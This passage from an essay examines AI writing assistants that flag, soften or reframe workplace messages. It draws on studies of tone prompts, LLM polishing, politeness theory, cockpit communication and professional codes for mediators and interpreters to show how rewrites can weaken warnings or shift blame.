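The assistant's frequent interventions are more worrying for colleagues. It held back at least one comment by 170 of the 175 people in the feedback group, because a neutral comment was enough to trigger it. A similar assistant at work might well stop "You merged without running the tests again", which states a fact without insult and doesn't need to sound humble. D'Alonzo and colleagues let participants post their originals, so each prompt was still easy to dismiss. But an employee who had to dismiss one for every plain sentence would soon start writing to avoid the prompts, or stop reading them.

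Pressure to accept a suggestion grows much faster when someone else learns that the sender declined it. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2026) proposes a system for programmers' forums such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The system detects an offensive comment, highlights the offensive words and offers milder versions. Unlike many tone tools, it is designed to keep the complaint and remove only the abuse. In one example, an order to delete a post, which included a swear word, becomes "delete the damn post".

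Cheriyan and colleagues say that writers must have the chance to keep their original comment, because otherwise the system would infringe their freedom of speech. But if a writer keeps it, the system informs the moderators, and the comment may not appear publicly by default.

This takes the proposal outside Thaler and Sunstein's definition. It doesn't formally forbid the original, but declining the rewrite is no longer "easy and cheap" if the writer is then reported to someone who can punish them or withhold the comment. The rewrite then works partly as a threat, which puts it closer to the coercive end of Barton and Grüne-Yanoff's scale. Some forums may have good reasons to accept that, such as stopping racist abuse, but they should then defend the system as enforcement and not as a suggestion.

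Nobody has measured how much this pressure changes what people write. Thirty students and computing professionals tried the system on a demonstration website, typing in offensive comments as asked. Nearly all found it helpful, but declining a rewrite in this test had no consequences for them.

In an office the same design would be more coercive, because the person who receives the report may also decide on pay or promotion. Suppose the engineer's manager gets a notice whenever somebody sends a message the assistant flagged. The engineer might accept the softened version to stay out of trouble. The colleague would then read only that payments "could" go down, a weaker warning than the engineer first wrote, even though nobody had overruled the engineer.

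### From strangers to colleagues

There appears to be no published field trial of tone prompts or suggested rewrites between colleagues. Researchers have tried nudges on staff email at a large healthcare organisation, but those aimed to reduce email use. The case for prompts at work therefore rests on experiments with strangers, political opponents, imaginary customers and bots.

Colleagues differ from all of these because they know who they are writing to and will meet again. This could make prompts either more or less effective. People who share an office already have good reasons to restrain themselves, so there may be fewer careless insults for a prompt to prevent, and a harsh message is more likely to be deliberate. But an accidental insult does more harm when the two people have to keep working together, so its sender would have more reason to be grateful for a prompt than someone on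 Twitter who will never hear from the other person again.

Colleagues who message each other often would also see prompts often. Twitter's prompt lost some of its effect within six weeks, when users saw no more than two a day, and the benefits of the gun-control chats had disappeared within three months. An engineer who writes dozens of messages a day could learn to click past a prompt within a week. A workplace assistant would probably keep people's attention only if it stepped in rarely.

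That requires accurate detection, and mild rudeness is much harder to detect than the abuse Twitter's program looked for. Cheriyan and colleagues trained their programs on Stack Overflow comments and tested them on 508 comments from programmers on Slack. Every comment flagged by the program for serious offence was offensive, but it missed 70% of such comments. The program for milder unfriendliness found more than half of the relevant comments, but only 27% of its flags were correct. Current language models may do better than the older ones used in this study. But roughly half the comments in the test were offensive, and the share would be much lower in a typical office, so false alarms would make up an even larger share of the flags people see.

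The employer's presence makes the results harder to interpret. An employee usually can't tell whether the assistant records a prompt or whether a manager can see how often someone dismissed one. That suspicion alone could make a harmless notice feel like pressure. Some people would accept every suggestion to be safe, and others would move their arguments to the phone or a private chat. In either case, the company's records would contain fewer harsh messages, and the employer might conclude that the prompts had made people kinder.

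A good trial would need to measure more than the number of harsh messages. It could give prompts to some teams and not others, then ask recipients how the messages came across and check whether they acted on them. For the engineer's message, that means checking whether the tests ran before Friday. The trial should also track whether people moved to other channels, and run long enough for the novelty to wear off.

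Even before such a trial, an employer can remove the most obvious source of pressure by letting employees switch the prompts off, keeping no record of who saw or dismissed them, and telling everyone so. If it records who declined, it should expect employees to treat the suggestions as instructions.

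## Softening: what is lost when the tone changes

Softening a simple request often changes only its tone. "Close the window" and "Would you close the window?" are the same request. A sender who accepts a softer version of any message usually assumes the same, but the assumption is less safe when the message criticises someone, predicts a failure and sets a limit, as the engineer's does.

### Why people soften what they write

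The best-known explanation is the politeness theory of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. They start from "face", a person's public self-image. Criticisms and requests threaten it, so speakers look for ways to reduce the threat. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, summarise the theory's four strategies. If the engineer wants the colleague to run the tests, they might look like this:

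- Bald on-record, which makes no attempt to reduce the threat: "Run the tests before you merge."
- Positive politeness, which affirms the listener: "You know the payments code best, so let's get those tests run."
- Negative politeness, which makes the request less of an imposition: "Sorry to ask, but could you possibly run the tests?"
- Off-record, which only hints: "Friday's release looks a bit risky."

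The choice of tone depends on who has more power, how well the two people know each other and how much the speaker is asking for. An engineer would probably write more cautiously to a manager than to a friend at the next desk.

Negative politeness relies heavily on hedges, words such as "could" and "a bit" that weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim. But people also hedge when they are unsure. If the engineer writes that payments "could" go down, the colleague can't tell whether the engineer is being tactful or thinks the failure is merely possible. With a hint, the reader has to work out what the writer wants and may get it wrong.

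### The softened message, part by part

The softened version of the engineer's message contains several hedges. The table compares it with the original.

| Part | Original | Softened version | What the colleague still learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "You merged without running the tests again, the third time this month" | "It looks like the tests didn't run before this merge, which has come up a few times this month" | That something went wrong more than once, but not exactly how often or who did it |
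| Warning | "If this ships on Friday, payments will go down" | "I'm a bit worried that payments could go down if it ships on Friday" | What might fail and when, but not how sure the engineer is |
| Judgement | "It's careless" | "Could you take more care with this?" | That the engineer wants more care, and perhaps that the engineer thinks there was too little |
| Refusal | "I'm not covering for you again" | "I'd rather not cover for it again" | That the engineer would prefer not to help, but might |

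Softening does the least damage to the fact, because the project's records still show three untested merges. But "the tests didn't run" could also describe a broken test server, so the colleague has less reason to check the records. Softening does more damage to the warning, because "I'm a bit worried" turns a prediction about payments into a remark about the engineer's feelings, and the colleague might respond with reassurance instead of running the tests.

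Softening damages the refusal most. No record can restore it, and a colleague planning next week's work could reasonably count on the engineer's help. When the engineer then says no, the colleague will feel let down, and the engineer will believe the warning was clear.

Softening did add a useful request that the original lacked. The original describes a problem, insults the person who caused it and leaves them to infer that somebody should run the tests before Friday. Because it is both rude and indirect, an assistant could make it kinder and clearer. "Could you take more care with this?" is only slightly clearer, since it doesn't mention the tests.

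None of these losses was necessary. Deleting "It's careless and" would remove the insult and leave the count, the prediction and the refusal unchanged. Changing "will" to "could" makes the message less accurate without removing any insult. So an assistant can change the tone and keep the meaning, but only if it distinguishes insults from strong claims and leaves the claims alone.

### Whether people notice the difference

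A sender who approves each rewrite could miss these changes. The engineer would read the softened version with the original in mind and, as in the experiments on email egocentrism, might still "hear" a firm refusal in "I'd rather not".

Even people who set out to check may disagree about whether a rewrite keeps the same meaning. Li and colleagues found this while preparing an experiment with AI agents that played Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. They had a language model rewrite 13 of the agents' remarks using each of Brown and Levinson's four strategies. They told the model to preserve the speaker's evidence and certainty, and they screened the results with automatic checks. Two members of the research team then judged the 49 rewrites that passed, without knowing which strategy each one was supposed to use.

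The two researchers mostly agreed about the strategy, with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.14 for whether the rewrites had kept their meaning, because one researcher flagged far more losses than the other.

Indirect rewrites lost the meaning most often and hedged rewrites least often. Both researchers thought it had survived in only 1 of 13 indirect rewrites, compared with 12 of 13 hedged ones. One indirect rewrite turned an accusation that a player looked like a wolf protecting a partner into "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." Even blunt rewrites kept the meaning only 7 times out of 10, so politeness wasn't the only cause of lost meaning.

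The high score for hedges is less reassuring than it looks, because the two researchers accepted as faithful a kind of rewrite that their own team considered likely to weaken a claim. Li and colleagues had left hedged rewrites out of their main experiment because hedging would also have changed how strongly speakers committed to their claims. The engineer might approve "could go down" just as easily. The sample was tiny and the sentences came from AI agents in a game, but two careful readers of the same sentences could not agree on what "the meaning" includes. Any company that promises its tool will change the tone and keep the meaning has to settle that question.

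### What a reader can still tell about the sender

A message also carries information about the person who wrote it, such as how angry or upset they are. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured how much of this gets through when a language model polishes the text. They treat polishing as a channel, rather like a phone line, with the sender's state at one end and the reader's estimate of it at the other. The method has four steps:

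1. Take a message that human annotators have scored for a quality such as hostility. The score stands in for the sender's state.
2. Ask a language model to polish the message before sending and keep its meaning.
3. Have a reader estimate the sender's state from the original and from the polished version. The main readers were classifiers, programs trained to score text.
4. Check how closely each set of estimates follows the human scores.

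Chen and Chen call the result retention:

retention = (correlation of estimates from polished text with the human scores) ÷ (correlation of estimates from original text with the human scores)

The correlation for toxicity, the measure of hostility, was 0.830 on the original comments and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had polished them. That is a retention of 42% (0.345 divided by 0.830).

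Chen and Chen repeated the measurement for 14 combinations of model and request, and compared how much of each signal was retained with the share of words changed. For every additional 10% of words changed, retention fell by 9.7 percentage points for toxicity and 7.8 points for politeness. It fell by less than one point each for irony, empathy, topic and whether a message was positive or negative.

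Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. When Chen and Chen translated the messages into German and back, 21% of the words changed, but 92% of the toxicity signal and 89% of the politeness signal survived. The polishing models removed hostility because they treated its usual markers as bad writing. Llama deleted swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it and exclamation marks from 71%.

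Polishing removed the most hostility from the most hostile messages. Among the milder comments, each one-point rise in the original's perceived hostility raised the classifier's hostility score for the polished version by 0.59 points. Beyond a certain level of hostility, the same rise added only 0.06. Chen and Chen compare this to an audio compressor, which turns down the loudest sounds until they are hardly louder than the rest. Llama turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The new version keeps the prediction but omits the person to blame, much as the rewrite of the engineer's first sentence omitted "you".

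#### Losses a reader can learn to undo

Some of this loss would matter less if readers could adjust for it. If an assistant always changed "careless" to "could take more care" and "reckless" to "really must take more care", colleagues would soon learn to translate back. Chen and Chen call this kind of loss a shift. But if the assistant changed both words to "could take more care", which they call a collapse, experience would not help colleagues tell which word the sender had written.

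To tell the two apart, Chen and Chen retrained the classifier on polished messages and tested it again. For toxicity after Llama's polishing, the correlation rose from 0.345 to 0.533, which recovers 39% of what the classifier had lost. For politeness, retraining recovered 54%. The rest appears to be a collapse, although a better reader might recover somewhat more. They also told a language model that an AI had polished the message and asked it to judge how the original writer felt. This recovered only 6% of the language model's own loss on toxicity. Just knowing that the engineer uses an assistant may therefore not help the colleague much.

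These figures come from a model that changed 36% of the words. Qwen3-14B, another open model, changed only 10% when given the same request, and kept 94% of the toxicity signal and 97% of the politeness signal. But when Chen and Chen asked for a more professional message, Qwen3-14B kept only 60% of the toxicity signal and Llama kept 28%. "Professional" is also one of the presets in Apple's Writing Tools, though Apple's models may behave differently.

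Chen and Chen also tried telling the models to preserve the writer's exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity. Qwen3-14B then kept all of the toxicity signal, but it barely rewrote the messages, changing just 2% of the words. Llama changed about as many words as before but kept only 64% of the signal, up from 42%.

Research at Warwick Business School supports this. Maddox (2026) reports in *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* that when a language model paraphrased 50,000 tweets about climate change, it made strong feelings, especially negative ones, more neutral. It did this even when the researchers told it to preserve the sentiment, and a more advanced model did the same. Chen and Chen found that sentiment survived almost untouched, but they only checked whether a message stayed positive, neutral or negative. Both findings can be true, because a message can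 stay negative while becoming much milder.

#### Whether the lost hostility matters

A defender of softening can reply that it is meant to remove hostility. That is a good reply when it comes to insults, and the results partly support it. Even after Llama's heavy editing, 93% of the signal about emotional intensity and 86% of the signal about distress remained, so the engineer's colleague could probably still tell that something was wrong.

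But anger can also convey information, which is why it sometimes wins concessions in negotiations. In the engineer's message, it shows that the third untested merge feels different from the first two and that the refusal is serious. Anger about payments tells the colleague very little, though, if the engineer gets just as angry about minor mistakes.

The engineer can convey this without an insult by writing "I'm angry that this has happened three times", so the reader doesn't have to guess it from the tone. The softened version describes the engineer as "a bit worried", which misreports the feeling. An assistant that removes an angry tone should at least not replace the anger with a milder emotion the sender doesn't feel.

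Softening can also distort comparisons between colleagues. Chen and Chen simulated a reader looking for the most hostile tenth of senders when half of all senders used Llama to polish their messages. The reader found 73% of the hostile senders who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who polished. On average, the classifier rated even the most hostile comments, once polished, as less hostile than unpolished comments from anywhere in the top 80% of the scale. In an office, someone who is merely curt and writes their own messages could look worse than a vicious colleague who uses the assistant.

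It is unclear how far these results apply to real colleagues. All the readers were software, and a person who has worked with the engineer for years has other ways to detect anger. Chen and Chen tested four small open models from 2024 and 2025, mostly on public comments and tweets, and gave each model one message at a time without the surrounding conversation. The engineer's message might lose less when softened, because it has no swearing or exclamation marks to delete. Neither these results nor the topic check in the gun-control chats can show whether a warning stays as certain after it is reworded.

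### Softened warnings in the cockpit

Better evidence about warnings comes from aviation, where investigators have recordings of what people said before something went wrong. In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) studied transcripts from eight airline accidents. They rated how much crew members softened their words, on a scale from aggravated ("Listen, close that damn window right now") through direct ("Close the window") to two degrees of mitigation, their word for softening.

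Crew members softened requests to superiors more than requests to subordinates. Remarks that raised a new topic tended to be more softened when nobody took the topic up than when a discussion followed. Suggestions the captain didn't adopt also tended to be more softened than those the captain did, though that comparison rests on only 62 suggestions.

Softening may not have caused these failures. Crew members probably hedge more when they are unsure, and a captain may be right to pass over a doubtful suggestion. All eight flights also ended in accidents, so the transcripts can't show how often softened remarks work on ordinary flights.

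Goguen and colleagues also found that crews spoke more directly once they recognised an emergency. People seem to drop some politeness when they know time is short. An assistant that softened every harsh message would put that politeness back when directness was most useful. In the engineer's case, it would make the Friday deadline sound less pressing.

The standard example is a United Airlines flight that ran out of fuel near Portland in 1978. Krifka, Martens and Schwarz quote the crew's warnings to the captain in *Group Interaction in the Cockpit*. When the captain suggested that enough fuel would remain after another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer replied, "Not enough", and added that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". Later, with the tanks nearly empty, the engineer reported, "Not very much more fuel", five minutes before the engines stopped.

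The last warning was a dangerous understatement because it left out that the plane was about to lose its engines and that the crew had to land immediately. But "Not enough" was blunt, and it didn't get the plane safely onto the ground either. The accident illustrates what can happen after a softened warning, but it is weak evidence that blunter wording would have prevented it.

In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave 157 American pilots short descriptions of another crew member's mistake, such as flying towards a thunderstorm, and asked for the exact words they would use to correct it. Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right". First officers, who rank below captains, mostly hinted, as in "That return at 25 miles looks mean", where the "return" is a storm on the radar. First officers were somewhat more direct when the risk was high, but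 they still hinted most often.

These results fit politeness theory's claim about power. The theory also implies that people should be more indirect about embarrassing mistakes, but the pilots didn't generally do this. Captains used more hints for such mistakes but also more commands. Fischer and Orasanu suggest that some may have been protecting the other pilot's feelings while others were reacting to the size of the error.

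In a separate study, 63 pilots rated how well different phrasings would get them to act while keeping relations in the crew good. Even when the risk was high, both captains and first officers preferred statements of shared duty, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", to commands. They rated phrasings that included a reason as more effective and no less direct.

Hints did better than the accident transcripts might suggest. Captains rated them above commands when the speaker was a first officer, and pilots found them more suitable for highly embarrassing mistakes than for minor ones. But these were opinions about written examples, and the definition of "effective" included a good atmosphere, which favours politeness. A pilot who prefers to receive hints may still miss one while looking for the runway.

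### When blunt warnings fail too

Supporters of softening can point out that recipients ignore harsh warnings too. The colleague may read "careless", spend the next hour composing a defence, and ignore the news about Friday, however clearly the engineer put it. Rudeness hurt medical teams' performance in the hospital experiment by Riskin and colleagues, which gives this some support. But the insults in that experiment weren't attached to a warning, so it can't show how often people reject a true warning because it is rude.

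The largest study of cockpit recordings suggests that the listener may matter as much as the wording. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, examined 172 accident transcripts and found that crew members had raised safety concerns in all but two. In 33 accidents, others in the cockpit repeatedly ignored or dismissed the concerns, and crews spoke up less where people listened badly.

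Two examples from Noort and colleagues show that both indirect and direct warnings can fail, though the study didn't compare polite warnings with rude ones. On one flight, the first officer complained about an unreliable altitude reading with "I hate the altitude jumping around". The captain, who was trying to see the ground, didn't respond. A plain statement that the plane could be too low might have worked better. On another flight, a flight engineer directly told the crew to "keep your airspeed up", but they were looking for a strobe light near the runway and ignored the warning.

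Softening is most dangerous when the reader doesn't yet know about the problem and has little time to find out. The reader then has to judge the problem mostly from the wording, and a hedge can make an urgent problem seem like it can wait. The danger is greater when a junior person writes to a senior one, because the writer has probably softened the message already and the assistant would soften it again.

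Rudeness does more damage when the reader already knows the facts and the writer needs their cooperation. A colleague who knows that the tests didn't run will learn nothing from the word "careless", but may become less willing to fix the problem.

The engineer's message falls into both situations. The colleague probably knows about the skipped tests but may have no idea that payments will fail. The insult can go, while the warning needs to stay as strong as the engineer believes it to be. The pilots' preference for shared duties and stated reasons suggests one way to write it:

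> We need to run the tests on this merge before Friday, because payments will go down if it ships as it is. This is the third untested merge this month, and I won't cover for the next one.

This version is politer than the original and more direct, since it finally says what has to happen. It keeps the count, the prediction and the refusal. It leaves out who skipped the tests, although the colleague will know. The word "we" makes the message kinder, but it also begins to change the content by presenting one person's mistake as a shared task.

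## Reframing: mediators, interpreters and editors compared

That "we" is a small step towards reframing, a technique mediators learn in training. The State of Minnesota's *Reframing to Resolve Conflict* defines it as restating what someone said in a less provocative and more productive way, often by replacing a demand with the need behind it. The US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service gives an example in *Reframing and Refocusing* (2022). When someone complains that a discussion is getting nowhere, the facilitator compliments the group on working hard on a challenging issue and asks what further information might help.

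By these definitions, a softened message might also count as reframed, since it is less provocative. *Mediators' reframing as a constitutive element of a reconciliatory argumentative style* (2021), a study of real mediation cases, found that reframing involves a change of issue, which the mediator may or may not support with arguments. So reframing, unlike softening, changes what the dispute is about, even if every fact in the message stays the same.

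You can tell a softened message from a reframed one by what would count as a good reply. If the engineer writes "Could you take more care with this?", the colleague can answer "Sorry, I'll run the tests from now on." If the engineer writes "Our merge process lets untested code through", a good answer is "Let's make the system refuse merges until the tests pass." The colleague can say that without admitting fault, because the reframed message moves the blame to the process, and so to whoever maintains it, who might be the engineer.

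### When the process really is at fault

The reframed sentence may be more accurate than the original. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises the psychologist James Reason's distinction between explaining errors by people's inattention, forgetfulness or carelessness (the person approach) and explaining them by working conditions and the defences that should catch mistakes (the system approach). In *Blame does not keep patients safe* (2019), Wolvaardt argues that if the system doesn't change, the next person in the job will repeat the error. If anyone on a team can merge untested code with one click, and several people have done it, telling one of them "you were careless" leaves out most of the problem.

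But blaming the process can also excuse the individual. According to *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, the early patient safety movement treated error as a product of badly designed systems. Critics later argued that this wrongly shifted all responsibility away from individuals, and many now favour a "just culture", which holds both individuals and systems to account. If the colleague clicked past a warning three times in a month while everyone else ran the tests, "our merge process lets untested code through" is true but evades the colleague's responsibility.

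The two descriptions are compatible, and the engineer could give both: "You've merged without running the tests three times this month, and our system shouldn't let anyone do that." A reframing that keeps only the second half misleads by omission.

The message doesn't contain the facts needed to choose between them, such as whether the system showed a warning and how often other people skip the tests. It is up to the engineer how to describe their own complaint, and the colleague can reply that the process is to blame. A manager or the whole team can check the records and settle the matter. An assistant could help by asking the engineer, "Could anyone have merged this without the tests?" If it answers that question itself without telling the engineer, it makes the colleague's defence for them, and the engineer unknowingly concedes a point.

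### What permits each role to change the words

Some professions that carry messages between people have written rules for doing so. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, requires mediation to rest on self-determination, in which "each party makes free and informed choices as to process and outcome". The parties can help choose the mediator and can withdraw. *Mediators Standards of Conduct* (2026), a code modelled largely on those of several state courts, also requires mediators to tell the parties that mediation is consensual and that the mediator can't force a settlement on them.

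These conditions make reframing much safer. If a mediator tells both colleagues that the real issue seems to be the merge process, the engineer can say, "No, my problem is that you keep skipping the tests." Both colleagues know the reframing came from the mediator, and either can reject it.

Interpreters may also work between two angry people, but they have far less freedom. Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021) requires them to convey crude language as the speaker used it. An interpreter "is not to tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements". The *National Standards of Practice* from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care similarly require medical interpreters to repeat everything, including remarks that seem rude, so that the others "know precisely what each speaker has said".

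Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) applies the rule to a defendant who shouts obscenities at a witness. The interpreter must interpret all of it, even when working as part of the defence team and even if it hurts the defence. The commentary does let interpreters convey emotion in a slightly weaker form. An interpreter shouldn't weep along with a witness, since that might look like mockery and the judge and jury can already see the tears. The engineer's colleague has only the text, so an assistant can't justify weakening the emotion in a message on the same grounds.

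Editors and secretaries work for the author. They may change a lot, even what a letter is about, because the author reads the result and decides whether to send it. Even so, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes the norm in copyediting as small, targeted changes that preserve the author's voice.

| Role | Who accepts the arrangement | Who can compare both versions | Freedom to change the words |
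|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Both parties | Both parties, when they meet together | Wide, but either party can object or leave |
| Interpreter | The court or clinic, and the people who rely on the interpreter | Often only the interpreter | Almost none |
| Editor or secretary | The author | The author | As much as the author approves |
| Assistant that reframes after sending | The employer | Neither colleague | As much as the employer configures |

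The comparison suggests two ways to get permission to change what a message is about. The author can approve the new text, or both people can knowingly accept a go-between whose reframings they can reject. An interpreter usually has neither. The speaker can't follow the translation and the listener can't follow the original, so neither might notice a change, which is a good reason for interpreters' strict rules.

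An assistant that reframes a message after the engineer sends it puts the two colleagues in the same position. An office dispute usually matters less than a trial, so a company might tolerate the removal of some rudeness where a court would not. But changing who is at fault alters the message much more than dropping an insult does, and no interpreter could defend it as a change of tone.

### A mediator's powers without the duties

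If the employer configures the assistant to turn personal criticism into statements about process and tells neither colleague, the assistant can decide what the dispute is about, as a mediator might try to do. But the colleagues lack the main protections in the *Model Standards*.

Neither colleague chose the assistant, and neither can object to a reframing they don't know about. Mediators must also avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any they find. The employer may well have one. An employer that refused to pay for automatic checks benefits when people blame the colleague, but if the colleague is a star programmer whom nobody wants to discipline, it benefits when people blame the process. Mediators must not pass on what someone tells them in private without that person's consent, whereas an administrator may be able to read the engineer's original message.

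The standards also forbid a mediator to "knowingly misrepresent any material fact or circumstance". A message under the engineer's name that blames the process presents that as the engineer's view. If the engineer disagrees, the message misrepresents what the colleague most needs to know before replying.

The *Model Standards* don't have the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them, and they weren't written for software. They are useful here because they list what people have thought necessary before trusting someone with this power. An assistant doesn't need to meet all of them if it lets the sender decide what to send. If it offers the process version to the engineer, and the engineer reads and accepts it, the assistant is working as an editor. The suggestions in the gun-control chats worked this way. Whether the colleague should also be told about the help is a separate question.

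But approval works only if the engineer notices the change, and someone who clicks a button marked "Friendlier" wouldn't expect the new version to shift the blame. An assistant that proposes a reframing could state the change in a note such as "This version blames the process instead of your colleague."

### Friends and managers do it all the time

A sceptic might say that this holds software to a standard people don't meet. A friend might tell the colleague, "Don't mind the engineer, they're just stressed about Friday," and a manager who hears the complaint might raise it at the next meeting as a problem with the merge process. Neither asks for consent, and requiring them to ask would make offices worse places to work.

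This is a fair point against demanding formal consent for every reframing. A manager also has authority over how the team works, and may decide to fix the process without discussing anyone's carelessness. But the colleague knows that the friend or the manager is speaking, and can discount what they say or ask the engineer. The closer comparison is a manager who opens the engineer's email, rewrites the complaint and sends it under the engineer's name. Most people would object to that even if the manager meant well and the new version was kinder.

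One assistant could also push thousands of disputes in the same direction, whereas a friend who always makes excuses for people affects a few conversations, and the people around them learn to allow for it.

### Reframing that nobody asked for

There is some evidence that language models push texts in a common direction, even when users ask for only small changes. Abdulhai and colleagues studied 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models, with instructions ranging from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only. They converted every version into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how far each revision had moved from the original draft.

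The students' own revisions were small and varied in direction, while the models' revisions were larger and mostly went in the same direction. This difference was still visible when the models were told to make minimal edits. Those edits also cut pronouns by 31–56%, whereas students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

Sometimes the conclusion changed too. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". A model asked to edit the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". This reversed the student's reason and removed the "perhaps", so an argument against the cars now reads more like a plan for introducing them.

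The measured shift covers all the essays, but the evidence that light edits altered conclusions is a set of examples. The expert comments may also have invited changes of substance, in which case the "minimal" edits were not strictly minimal, although students with the same comments changed less. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 100 people writing about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a language model produced a 68.9% higher proportion of neutral essays than those who had no AI. The heavy users let the model write much of the text, so this result is weak evidence about light editing.

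A model has fewer opportunities to change the meaning of a three-sentence message than of an essay. Still, the engineer's complaint depends on the "you" in its first sentence, which the softened version left out.

Another danger is that an assistant may adjust the rest of a message to match its first change. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of AI rewrites, examines what happens when an AI editor notices that it has altered a claim and rewrites the surrounding passage to fit instead of undoing the change. In the engineer's message, "I'm not covering for you again" makes little sense once the assistant has blamed the process, so a rewrite that kept the message consistent would drop it. The result would read smoothly, and the engineer would have fewer clues that anything had gone wrong.

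### Mediation in the open

The largest experiments on AI mediation told people what the system was doing. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with 5,734 people in the UK. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. Small groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in five steps:

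1. Each person wrote a private opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system put forward the statements that did best in this simulated election.
3. The participants ranked those statements themselves.
4. They wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revised the statement, and they ranked the new versions.

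Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In a separate comparison, they preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. These mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system beats a professional.

Groups were less divided after using the system. The gap between the shares of people on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, so more people ended up on the same side. The gap didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. Tessler and colleagues saw groups converge similarly in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come more from the procedure than from the AI.

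Unlike a secretly reframed message, the group statement was a proposal in nobody's name, and people could criticise it before choosing a final version. The revised statements also gave minority views somewhat more weight than their share of the group.

The results transfer less well to the substance of the engineer's dispute. People can reasonably compromise on the voting age, but whether payments will fail on Friday is a factual question, and the system doesn't check facts. The system also aims for statements that people will endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working things out together. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a disagreement that persists. The engineer and the colleague might both accept "We disagree about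 whether small changes need tests", which would be more useful than a vague sentence about teamwork.

In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants never spoke to each other directly. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this may sacrifice trust, empathy and reciprocity. That loss would matter more for two people who share a codebase than for strangers who will never meet again.

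An AI mediator can also join a conversation without changing anyone's messages. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey. A language model played the buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The mediator read the chat and could add its own messages, for example to suggest a trade-off.

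On a scale from 0 to 1, sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 afterwards. It didn't fall significantly after human mediators' messages or, in disputes with no mediator, at the points where a model would have stepped in. A language model scored the emotions, and its ratings of anger agreed only moderately with people's. The AI mediator also didn't clearly lead to more settlements. Someone walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Participants could see that a mediator was present but learned only afterwards that it was an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a mediator they know is an AI.

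Hale and Gratch also cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely. Removing the engineer's anger before the colleague sees it does nearly the opposite. If both colleagues had agreed to use the assistant, it could deliver the message as written and add a note under its own name: "Who will run the tests before Friday? And should the system have allowed this merge?" The colleague would still have to read "careless", but could respond to the question about the process without mistaking it for the engineer's view.

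## Author autonomy and paternalism

A colleague who reads a message with an engineer's name on it assumes that the engineer means what it says and chose to say it. The assumption is true when the engineer has author autonomy, which means they control the message and endorse it. They control it if they decide what it contains and whether it goes out, and they endorse it if they would still stand by it after thinking it over.

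The idea of endorsement comes from philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who argued that acting on a desire isn't enough for autonomy. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing the craving would go away is acting on a desire they don't endorse. Similarly, an engineer who types "careless" at midnight and regrets it at breakfast had full control of the message but didn't endorse it.

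Conversely, an assistant could send a message that the engineer would have approved, without giving them any say in it. Defenders of softening usually appeal to endorsement ("you'll be glad in the morning"), and critics to control ("those aren't my words").

### Four routes to a softer message

The easiest case is when the engineer selects the message and asks the assistant to take out the insult, because the engineer wanted the change and can read the result before sending it. But the engineer asked only for that change. If the new version also weakens the warning and the engineer doesn't notice, they have lost some control over what the message says.

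Now suppose the vendor switched the feature on, and a finished rewrite appears above the Send button whenever a message seems harsh. The engineer is late for a meeting and taps the rewrite. They agreed to send it, but they never asked for another version and may not have compared the two. One way to judge this is to imagine showing the engineer both versions the next day. They probably wouldn't mind losing the word "careless", but they might be annoyed to learn that they had told the colleague "I'd rather not cover for it again" when they meant that they wouldn't. Marking the changed words before the engineer taps would prevent much of this, though it would add a few seconds.

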